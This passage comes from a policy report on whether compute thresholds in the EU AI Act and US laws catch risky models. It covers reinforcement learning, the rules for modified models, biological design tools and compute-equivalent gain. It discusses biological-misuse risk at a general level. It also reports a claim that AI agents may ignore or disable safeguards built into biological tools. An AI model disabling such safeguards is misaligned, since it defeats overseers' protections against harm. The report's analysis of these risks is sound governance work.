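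One objection is that a model can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and on that measure the trained models stayed ahead of the base models even with many attempts. But luck can't explain all of the original result, because Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems and found sound reasoning for most of those problems.

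Another objection is that the runs were too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 Nvidia study, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that its base model failed no matter how many times it tried. Epoch AI also thinks more reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that it could not have done before with any amount of inference compute.

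The evidence from R1-Zero fits the first view fairly well. DeepSeek concluded that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. V3's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. Both views may be right, since short runs may mostly draw out existing ability while long runs add some.

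If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, pre-training compute remains a reasonable guide to how capable a model could become, and regulators can learn a lot by testing the base model. Evaluators would have to give it many attempts at each task, or a small amount of further training first, because a single attempt would make it look much weaker than it is. A company that publishes a base model would also be releasing most of the ability that others later draw out of it.

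If reinforcement learning creates ability, no test of the base model can be relied on to reveal it, and the regulator has to re-examine the model after every substantial run. But creating ability seems to take longer training, which uses more compute, so the compute count would rise with the ability, at least to some extent. Runs that use little compute are the hardest for a compute screen to register, but a test of the base model is most likely to help with those runs.

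Which view is right may not matter much to someone who wants to misuse a model and can't check its answers. Training might take a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts and make it succeed on the first try most of the time.

### Whether the miss is structural

The EU count excludes the compute used to train a teacher model, but it includes the compute used in reinforcement learning to generate every attempt, right or wrong, and to update the model. But each operation spent on reinforcement learning counts the same as one spent on pre-training, even though it may improve the model far more.

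Researchers at Epoch AI and DeepMind compare GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They believe OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, using less than a tenth of GPT-4o's training compute to do so. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. They think spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The comparison is rough and somewhat overstates the effect of the additional training, because o1 also used more inference compute.

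OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures from December 2026, as reported in the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show nearly the same loss for GPT-4o and o1, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

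A limit on loss would miss this class of model completely. A limit on training compute does slightly better, because reinforcement learning adds to the total. But a threshold low enough to catch R1-Zero, at about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, would in practice also catch V3's base model, at 3.3 × 10^24. The screen therefore can't distinguish the models of developers who use reinforcement learning well from those of developers who don't, and moving the threshold would not fix this in practice.

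This could change as the technique spreads. If every new language model had a similar amount of equally good reinforcement learning, total training compute would rank them properly again, and lowering the threshold would correct for the remaining effect, as it does for other gains in efficiency. As of late 2026, nearly all leading models have had such training, but its quality still varies with the tasks and checkers each developer has built. Anthropic has several thousand training environments for reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网科技. Most of the value of a good environment lies in its design, which a count of operations can't measure.

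### The growing share of reinforcement learning

The gap would also shrink if reinforcement learning used much more compute. When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to the Epoch AI and DeepMind paper. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis still described companies' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pre-training. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, attributed the major recent gains in capability to increases in reinforcement-learning compute.

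The leading American companies generally don't publish how they divide their compute, so the clearest public figures for 2026 come from Cursor, which builds on an open model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May, the newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share at 85%. Not all of this compute went to reinforcement learning, since Moonshot, which made the base model, also mentioned continued pre-training in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

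Further gains may take more compute than the first ones did. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train the largest models. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong grade gives at most one bit of information about a whole attempt, and Cursor says its attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. R1-Zero could still have improved with little compute if its base model was already close to solving the problems. Epoch AI replies that the data on scaling up reinforcement learning are thin, and that the technique has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

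Even a large increase in reinforcement learning compute might leave a model below the threshold. A developer that started from V3's base model would have to use 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, twice the compute used for pre-training, to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly a hundred or more times what R1-Zero used.

Even with this growth, some of the most capable models have stayed below the American threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figure covers all the compute that California counts, most of that year's Claude models were not "frontier models" under Californian law. It isn't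 clear how much of this is due to reinforcement learning and how much to more efficient pre-training.

### Reward models and value models

The European Commission lets providers leave some of the computation behind reinforcement learning out of the EU count, namely the training of "auxiliary" models. Its two examples are reward models, which score answers that no simple program can check, and value models, which predict the final reward partway through an answer. The exemption covers only their training. The guidelines don't mention the compute needed to run them, but it presumably counts under the general rule because it contributes to the main model's capabilities.

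The exemption made almost no difference for R1. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, with each answer at most 8,192 tokens long. Training a model of V3's size on all of this data takes at most about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train V3.

This omission could matter more for an older method, proximal policy optimisation, which trains a value model alongside the main one, usually at a similar size. Generating and learning from a token takes about eight operations per parameter in the main model, and training the value model takes another six, so the EU count would leave out six of every 14 operations. DeepSeek's method needs no value model because it compares each answer with the others in its group. Two developers could therefore report the same total even if one had used far more computation.

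Reward models may also be becoming more important. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers note that OpenAI's researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A very good reward model could take a lot of compute to train and then be used to improve many other models, much like a teacher in distillation. The Commission exempts the reward model even if it is the same model as the one being trained, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that all computation that directly updates a model's parameters counts.

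### The one-third rule

A company that improves somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change.

If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise.

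Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. By Moonshot's published figures, Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on about 30 trillion tokens in two stages, which comes to roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the rule, Cursor would become the provider by adding a third of that, or 2 × 10^24. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's compute, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. The cumulative count also includes Moonshot's training, because Cursor started from existing parameters, so the total would be 2.4 × 10^25.

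On these figures, Composer 2 would be presumed to carry systemic risk, although the model it came from would not. Cursor could still argue that a programming model is too narrow to be general-purpose. The total is well below the American threshold of 10^26. Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much compute, which would probably exceed the American threshold too.

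The rule gives the opposite result for training that uses little compute. If a company other than DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero from V3's base model, it would not have become a provider under the one-third test. A third of V3's compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the run used a small fraction of that, although the AIME score rose by 62 percentage points. The Commission could fall back on its broader test of significant change, since the compute figure is only indicative. But it tells companies in its guidance that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and ties these circumstances to the one-third figure.

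If V3's training compute had been secret and impossible to estimate, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would have applied, and the run might have exceeded it. The same change can therefore make a company a provider or not, depending on how much the original developer has published.

Training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so the European Commission uses a relative figure to treat large and small models alike. It expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to justify new duties. That seems reasonable, but a smaller modification may also do so. The Commission concedes that few modifications met the test in 2025 and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

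There is also a narrow gap between the one-third rule and the main threshold. For example, one company might train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company might add 2 × 10^24. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original. The second company is not a provider by the indicative test, and the first company's model is below 10^25, so neither has to notify the Commission. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

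### The 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower figure for a different purpose. They wanted to decide when fine-tuning should count towards the threshold in the American executive order, which was still in force when they wrote. They thought counting all of it was impractical, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone, and fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. They suggested counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one run or across several, which they argued would separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining.

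They derived the figure from a scaling law for pre-training, in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured losses vary by about 1%, so they looked for a fall of 2%, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. The compute has to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

This is a sensible way to find the smallest amount of extra pre-training that makes a detectable difference, but it is a poor guide to reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model's mathematical ability with a tenth of that compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention an exception, a fine-tuning method that drastically improved results on practical tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

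| Training run | Extra compute, as a share of the original | Above 15%? | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, by Epoch AI's estimate | About 20% | Yes | No |
| R1-Zero, by DeepSeek's figures | Under 4% | No | No |
| DeepScaleR | Under 3% | No | No |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | Yes | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Yes | Yes |

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have counted under the 15% rule if Epoch AI's estimate had been right, but by DeepSeek's own figures it was far below 15%. Counting it would not have changed the screen's result, because a run just over 15% of the original training compute can bring the total past 10^26 FLOP only if the original training took at least 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. V3's took about a twenty-sixth of that.

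## Narrow biological design tools

Distilled students, models that reason at length and models improved by reinforcement learning are all general language models, the kind lawmakers had in mind when they set compute thresholds. A biological design tool is usually a narrower model that learns from biological data, predicts or designs molecules or sequences, and can't hold a conversation. Today's compute screens miss these tools because training them takes little compute and because the laws cover only models with general abilities. Lowering the threshold alone would therefore not bring them in.

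### What the tools do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The order of the letters largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a shape in the laboratory is slow, but structure predictors such as AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold estimate it from the letters alone. Protein design tools work in the opposite direction, proposing sequences that might have a shape or function the user specifies. Genome models learn from DNA, which is written with four letters.

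Many of these tools learn much as language models do. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and ESMC, a protein model from the research organisation Biohub, learns by filling in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. ESMC gets no direct information about shape or function, but evolution tends to keep proteins that work, so the patterns in billions of sequences carry a good deal of information about both.

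Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, can judge a mutation by comparing two probabilities:

score = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

A very negative score means the change is unlike what evolution has kept, so it may well be harmful. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports that the model can predict the effects of variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without further training for the task.

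The medical benefits are substantial. Biohub (2026) used a structure predictor built on ESMC to design proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36% to 88% of the compact designs attached to their target, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the antibody-based designs. The computer search took days instead of months or years.

A general language model can explain a biology paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. A design tool returns a sequence, a set of coordinates or a score, which the user must work out how to use. The main risk from a language model is that it gives more people access to existing knowledge, while a design tool could let a skilled person do something new. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, warned that the tools could shorten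 the development of a biological weapon and make the worst possible outcome worse. They knew of no recorded attempt to misuse one, and expected the danger to come first from well-resourced experts, such as those in state programmes.

### Compute figures

Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU threshold is 27,000 times that figure. The training ran for four weeks on eight graphics processors, which would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 cloud prices.

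The largest biological models are much bigger than this but still below the threshold.

| Model | Learns from | Parameters | Training compute, FLOP | Share of the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Protein sequences and structures | 130 million | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | 0.004% |
| ESM3, small open version | Protein sequences, structures and functions | 1.4 billion | About 6.5 × 10^21 for one pass through the data | 0.06% |
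| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 7 billion | About 1.0 × 10^23 | 1% |
| ESMC, largest version | Protein sequences | 6 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 6% |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein sequences, structures and functions | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 40 billion | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |

The figures for Evo 2 and the small ESM3 are six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This formula is only approximate for Evo 2, which isn't a standard transformer, but Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* also puts its compute at about twice that of ESM3. The figure for ESMC is from Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*, the description published with the model. ESMC, which Biohub included in its open release of May 2026, took less than a quarter of the compute of the largest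 ESM3.

It is unclear whether biological models will soon reach the screens' compute thresholds. An early 2024 survey, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, found that their training compute had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, a model would have passed 10^25 FLOP within a year of Evo 2. But in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which covered more than 360 models, Villalobos and Atanasov found that the fast growth lasted from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly. In a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, reported training compute still ranged from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP. So if any of these tools is dangerous, the EU and American screens would currently miss it.

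### Outside the legal definitions

More compute would not necessarily change this. The largest ESM3 model used ten times the compute required by the European Commission's test for general-purpose models, but it fails the test because it generates proteins, not language, images or video.

The AI Act is less clear than the guidelines. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, point out that the Act requires "significant generality" without defining it. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should qualify. ESM3 fits that description and can do many different tasks within protein science. But the next recital's examples are text, audio, images and video. The Commission's guidelines single out language on the grounds that it lets a model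 communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they list models of "physical systems" among those outside the definition.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. That seems right as a prediction of how the Commission would act, although the guidelines don't bind the courts. The Act is even less likely to cover the small version, which anyone can download, than they suggest. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but that figure is for the largest version. The small one probably took less than 10^23, so it would fail both parts of the Commission's test. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP doesn't solve the problem either, because it covers only general-purpose models, even though the Act's list of criteria mentions biological sequences.

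The California and New York laws cover only foundation models, which must be trained on "broad" data. It is debatable whether trillions of letters of DNA from across all life qualify. This makes no practical difference today, because the larger Evo 2 model used 45 times less training compute than the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The 10^23 threshold for biological models

The compute test in Executive Order 14110 applied to models whether or not they were general-purpose. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23. Companies with models above either threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and what their adversarial tests had found. The thresholds were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce could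 replace them.

A few months later, Epoch AI checked nearly a hundred biological sequence models and found one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap Research. Its developers were in China, so an American reporting duty probably could not have applied to them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

The largest ESM3 exceeded the order's threshold tenfold in 2024. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, and the training compute for its larger version would have been 22 times the threshold. The smaller version's comes to 1.008 × 10^23 by the standard formula, so whether its developers had to report it could have depended on how they rounded the number of parameters. ESMC would have exceeded the threshold too. By late 2026, the threshold would have picked out a handful of well-known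 models, most of them from well-funded organisations, which is roughly what a screen should do if those are the right models to flag.

The wording of the lower threshold left two gaps. The first, which Epoch AI pointed out, came from the word "primarily". Galactica, a scientific language model with 120 billion parameters, took more than 10^23 operations to train and learned partly from biological databases, but biological data was a minority of its training data. A language model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still not be trained primarily on biological data. The second gap came from the word "sequence". Tools for designing small molecules, one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's 2026 survey, typically learn from databases of chemical compounds, so the threshold probably didn't apply to them.

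No compute threshold now in law has a lower level for biology, and the lower level that was revoked seems to have no federal replacement. The remaining oversight is mostly voluntary. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were leading general language models. About 95% of the leading language models had documented safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Evo 2 is one of the exceptions, since its developers assessed its risks and left some data out of its training.

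### Whether risk rises with compute

Heim and Koessler supported a compute threshold in a specialised field only if compute was strongly related to risk and the threshold did not cover too many developers. Despite their doubts about narrow biological tools, they thought a threshold might make sense for large biological language models such as ESM3.

Some evidence supports the first condition. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports a test of what the ESMC models have learned about protein structure. For a protein with L amino acids, the score is the share of the model's L most confident predictions of which pairs touch when the protein folds that are correct. The score rose predictably with training compute across several orders of magnitude, and small experiments predicted the larger models' results well. Brixi and colleagues found that the larger Evo 2 model predicted DNA better than the smaller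 one.

The ESMC results also show how fast such a relationship can shift. The version with 600 million parameters matches an older ESM2 model with 3 billion and comes close to one with 15 billion. A regulator could correct for this by lowering the threshold, as with other efficiency gains.

It is harder to correct for the gap between a model's ability to model proteins and the danger it poses. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data. The model was then poor at predicting the sequences of such viruses, and its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in experiments. Evo 2 had used more compute than any earlier biological model, so a compute screen would rank it first, yet it was weak in the field that worries biosecurity specialists most. A much smaller model with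 different training data could be of greater concern.

Epoch AI, a group best known for estimating training compute, reached a similar view in its 2026 survey. It thinks the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. It also reports that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold, so a threshold between the two would mainly sort models by method. Models also get some of their ability from compute used when they are run. Brixi and colleagues found that letting Evo 2 search among candidate sequences gave them more control over its designs, and that more search gave better results.

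The second condition fails if the threshold is low enough to cover the narrow tools. A threshold that caught RoseTTAFold would apply to any laboratory with about $10,000 to spend on computing. Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that the research groups are spread across many jurisdictions, which makes self-regulation and enforcement harder. The old threshold of 10^23 avoided that burden but missed nearly all the tools.

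### Rating tools by their potential for misuse

One way to test whether training compute identifies the right tools is to rate them without it. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this in their 2025 Global Risk Index. Zakaria (2026) outlines the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, ranging from protein engineering and vaccine design to the automation of experiments. For 57 of the most advanced, they assessed which abilities could help someone do harm, how mature the tool was and how easy it was to get, then combined the results into an overall score.

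RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed individual follow-up. The other 29 required no immediate action. Zakaria adds that more than 60% of the Red tools were open source, and that most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the study.

The criteria Zakaria lists don't include training compute. Comparing the ratings with the tools' compute would test the premise of a biological threshold quite directly, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would also be difficult, because Epoch AI found compute estimates for only a small part of the field.

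The index can't show how common dangerous tools are, because the researchers deliberately chose advanced ones. The 23% rated Red may be far from the share among all 1,131 tools. The ratings also depend on judgements about harms that nobody has observed. Qureshi and colleagues, who favour regulating ESM3, acknowledge that other researchers think current tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk and that there are few robust models of that risk. A Red rating is therefore better treated as a reason to evaluate a tool than as proof that it is dangerous.

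RAND is now turning the index into an observatory that will use automated searches to find new tools, then use language models to sort them for expert review. It will publish summaries on a public site and share the detailed assessments with trusted governments.

### Expertise and agents

A common reason for worrying less about these tools is that few people can use them. Many have no convenient interface, and the user has to choose the right tool, prepare data in the right format, set the options and judge whether the output makes biological sense. Someone then has to make and test the result, and most designs from today's tools still need a lot of filtering. On this view, the tools add little for a novice, and few people have the expertise to misuse them.

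General agents weaken the part of this argument that concerns software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on seven leading language models. On questions about which tool performs a given function, many scored around 80%, although the multiple-choice version offered 53 options. All did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents then did simple exercises with ESM3 and one other highly rated tool. They could often operate the tools, but most did not do so consistently, and they frequently failed because of ordinary data-handling mistakes. Adding more biological information to the instructions did not reliably help.

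Models available only through their developers' services often refused the riskier questions and tasks, or a filter blocked those requests. Lee and colleagues worked entirely on computers and did not check whether any of the designed proteins would function. Their results are good evidence that agents can make the tools easier to run, but provide little evidence about the laboratory work that follows.

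The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that evaluators should test agents and biological tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. Such testing could cover some of the risks that the compute screen misses. If the agent is built on a large general model, the EU screen flags that model, and its provider could assess its risks with common biological tools attached. But this would not cover an expert who needs no agent, or an agent built on a capable model below the threshold. The Forum also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into an individual tool are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them.

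### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to a combination of AI models, biological datasets and the manufacturing that turns a design into a physical product. Controls can apply to any of the three, but only some controls can serve as a screen.

| Measure | What triggers it | When it acts | Can it replace the compute screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data criterion | Use of listed kinds of biological data | Before training | Yes |
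| List of capabilities | A function that the developer intends or a test finds | Before training or after it | Yes, if developers declare intended functions |
| Managed access | A tool's risk level | At release and during use | No, because someone must first rate the tool |
| DNA synthesis screening | An order for a sequence of concern | After design, before manufacture | No, but it works whatever model produced the design |

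A data criterion would require developers to notify a regulator if they planned to train on certain data about pathogens, however little compute they used. Like compute, the data is known before training starts, and an auditor can check it against the developer's records. Such a criterion might also flag few models. Of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's survey with information on their training data, 38 (under 4%) used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Many of those 38 may serve vaccine research or disease surveillance, so reviewers would still have to separate useful work from dangerous work.

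Developers already leave out some training data as a safeguard, as with Evo 2. The developers of the small open ESM3 removed viral data and some proteins from other regulated organisms, according to Biohub's model description, *esm3-sm-open-v1*. Viral proteins make up only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a widely used database, so leaving them out need not weaken a general protein model much. But others can train an open model further, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this may partly restore what the developer left out and that AI agents could help. A data criterion would therefore have to cover later training too, including by people other than the original developer. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey started from an existing model.

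A list of capabilities comes closer to what the regulator cares about. Moulange and colleagues suggest following the US policy on risky biological research, which lists "experiments of concern" regardless of the technology used, and call for a similarly precise definition of a design tool of concern. A developer usually knows what a narrow tool is for, so it could declare a listed function before training. Broad models such as ESM3 are harder because users find functions the developer did not plan, and someone has to test for them afterwards. A detailed public list could also point malicious users to the tools that matter most. Probably for a similar reason, Epoch AI shares its information on individual models' safeguards only with people who have a legitimate interest.

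Developers can manage access to a tool when they release it. *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, from the security non-profit NTI, describes a framework that assigns risk levels to tools, sets tiers of access, and checks that users are legitimate. ESM3 already had a simple version, in which anyone could download the smallest model but had to use the two larger ones through the developer's filtered service. Managed access protects only tools whose parameters stay private. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that people downloaded the Evo 2 model more than 88,000 times from one site and more than 100,000 times from another in its first year, and no access rule can now recall those copies. Managed access also hinders science, since outside researchers rely on open models to check and extend each other's work.

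Synthesis screening happens later still, when somebody wants to turn a design into DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with known sequences of concern and check who the customer is. They need no information about the model, its training compute or its legal category, so screening applies equally to designs from a tiny university tool and a frontier agent. Moulange and colleagues included synthesis screening among the seven most promising of their 25 measures. RAND's nine measures of August 2026 also span several stages, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). They include managing access to biological tools and datasets, disrupting access to materials, and detecting signs of misuse.

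AI also makes screening harder, because a newly designed sequence may not resemble anything on the list. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software can detect some AI-reworked sequences but will need constant updating. Screening is also only as effective as its coverage, and the Forum cites an open letter of June 2026 in support of mandatory screening and record-keeping. Even with universal screening, a regulator would learn little about which models are dangerous. Screening could stop some of the harm from a tool that the compute screen missed, but the tool would remain unexamined and available to anyone who had already downloaded it.

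## Converting different kinds of compute into one number

A regulator could express every improvement to a model as an equivalent amount of training compute, add it to the count, and keep the existing threshold. This would be simpler than writing separate rules for distillation, long reasoning, and reinforcement learning that uses little compute, because one model may have benefited from all three and the rules would overlap. The conversion might work for language models, but it would do little for biological design tools, whose danger depends more on their data than on compute.

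### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after pre-training. The compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more training compute that would have improved the model by the same amount:

g = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's score. Researchers estimate C′ from larger models of the same family that lack the improvement.

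One estimate concerns Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20, although the fine-tuning added only about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute. Another estimate concerns prompts that get a model to reason step by step. On some mathematics tests, these prompts helped a version of Google's PaLM model more than a ninefold increase in size did, a gain of about 9 with no extra training.

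Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own. Those results often gave only a lower bound, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure.

### Forming an adjusted count

An adjusted count multiplies the two quantities:

adjusted count = counted compute × g

This adjustment could change a screen's result for DeepSeek's R1. R1's counted compute is about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Ruiloba Portilla cites a tenfold gain for reasoning models on three science and mathematics benchmarks. Multiplying R1's count by ten gives 3.4 × 10^25, well over the threshold. V3, the model R1 was built from, gets no adjustment and stays at 3.3 × 10^24. The adjusted count separates the two models, which no threshold on the raw count could do in practice. However, part of R1's gain depends on inference compute.

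Pistillo and Villalobos propose a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which has the same effect as multiplying each distilled model's compute count by a fixed factor of ten.

The law would also have to specify which count to multiply. The invented student's own training took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and its cumulative EU count, which includes the compute for all the text its teacher wrote, was 1.6 × 10^25. With a gain of ten, the first figure becomes 2.4 × 10^24, below both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26, and the second becomes 1.6 × 10^26, above both. The first calculation is correct because the gain already reflects what the student learned from its teacher, so multiplying the cumulative count would include the teacher's contribution twice.

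Giving each kind of operation a fixed weight, with a high one for reinforcement learning, and adding up the results fails when developers use different amounts of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 1% of V3's compute, so each of its operations would need a weight of about 900 to produce a tenfold gain. Cursor added about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to the base model of Composer 2. If half of that was reinforcement learning, the same weight would give Composer 2 an adjusted count of about 8 × 10^27, eighty times the American threshold. The first operations probably helped much more than the later ones, which a single weight cannot represent.

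### The choice of benchmark

Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers, using about 10% as much compute as pre-training had. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain on four benchmarks. The last column applies each gain to a hypothetical model trained with 10^23 FLOP.

| Benchmark | Subject | Gain | Adjusted count, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | School word problems | 5 | 5 × 10^23 |
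| MMLU-STEM | Multiple-choice science and mathematics | 5 | 5 × 10^23 |
| OCWCourses | University science problems | 67 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,700 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

Depending on the estimate, the same fine-tuning could leave the model at a twentieth of the EU threshold or put it above the American one. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. A gain may be very large only because extra pre-training hardly helps on that test, so an unimproved model would need an enormous amount of it to catch up. If no amount of pre-training would be enough, as with tasks that require browsing the web, the gain can't be given a meaningful number.

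A regulator could average the gain over many benchmarks, but the average might be small for a model that improved a lot at one dangerous task and not at all at the others.

### The choice of base model

Step-by-step prompts usually helped bigger models more, and small versions of Toolformer did not learn to use tools well. The ninefold figure for PaLM was also probably too high, because the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size and was easy to match. Davidson and colleagues got smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with newer models.

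Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore replace the single number with a function, f(C), whose value can change with the amount of compute. They studied improvements in pre-training, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of large training runs in 2017. A regulator who measured the gain on small models and applied it to large ones would have greatly underestimated the gain for large models.

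Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that the choice between two common training algorithms made about the same difference at every scale they tested. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides advances into those that give their full benefit only with a lot of compute and those that help at any scale.

The result also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, the same type as V3. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at about a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. A law that used adjusted counts would have to specify a reference model and when to replace it.

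### Combining several gains

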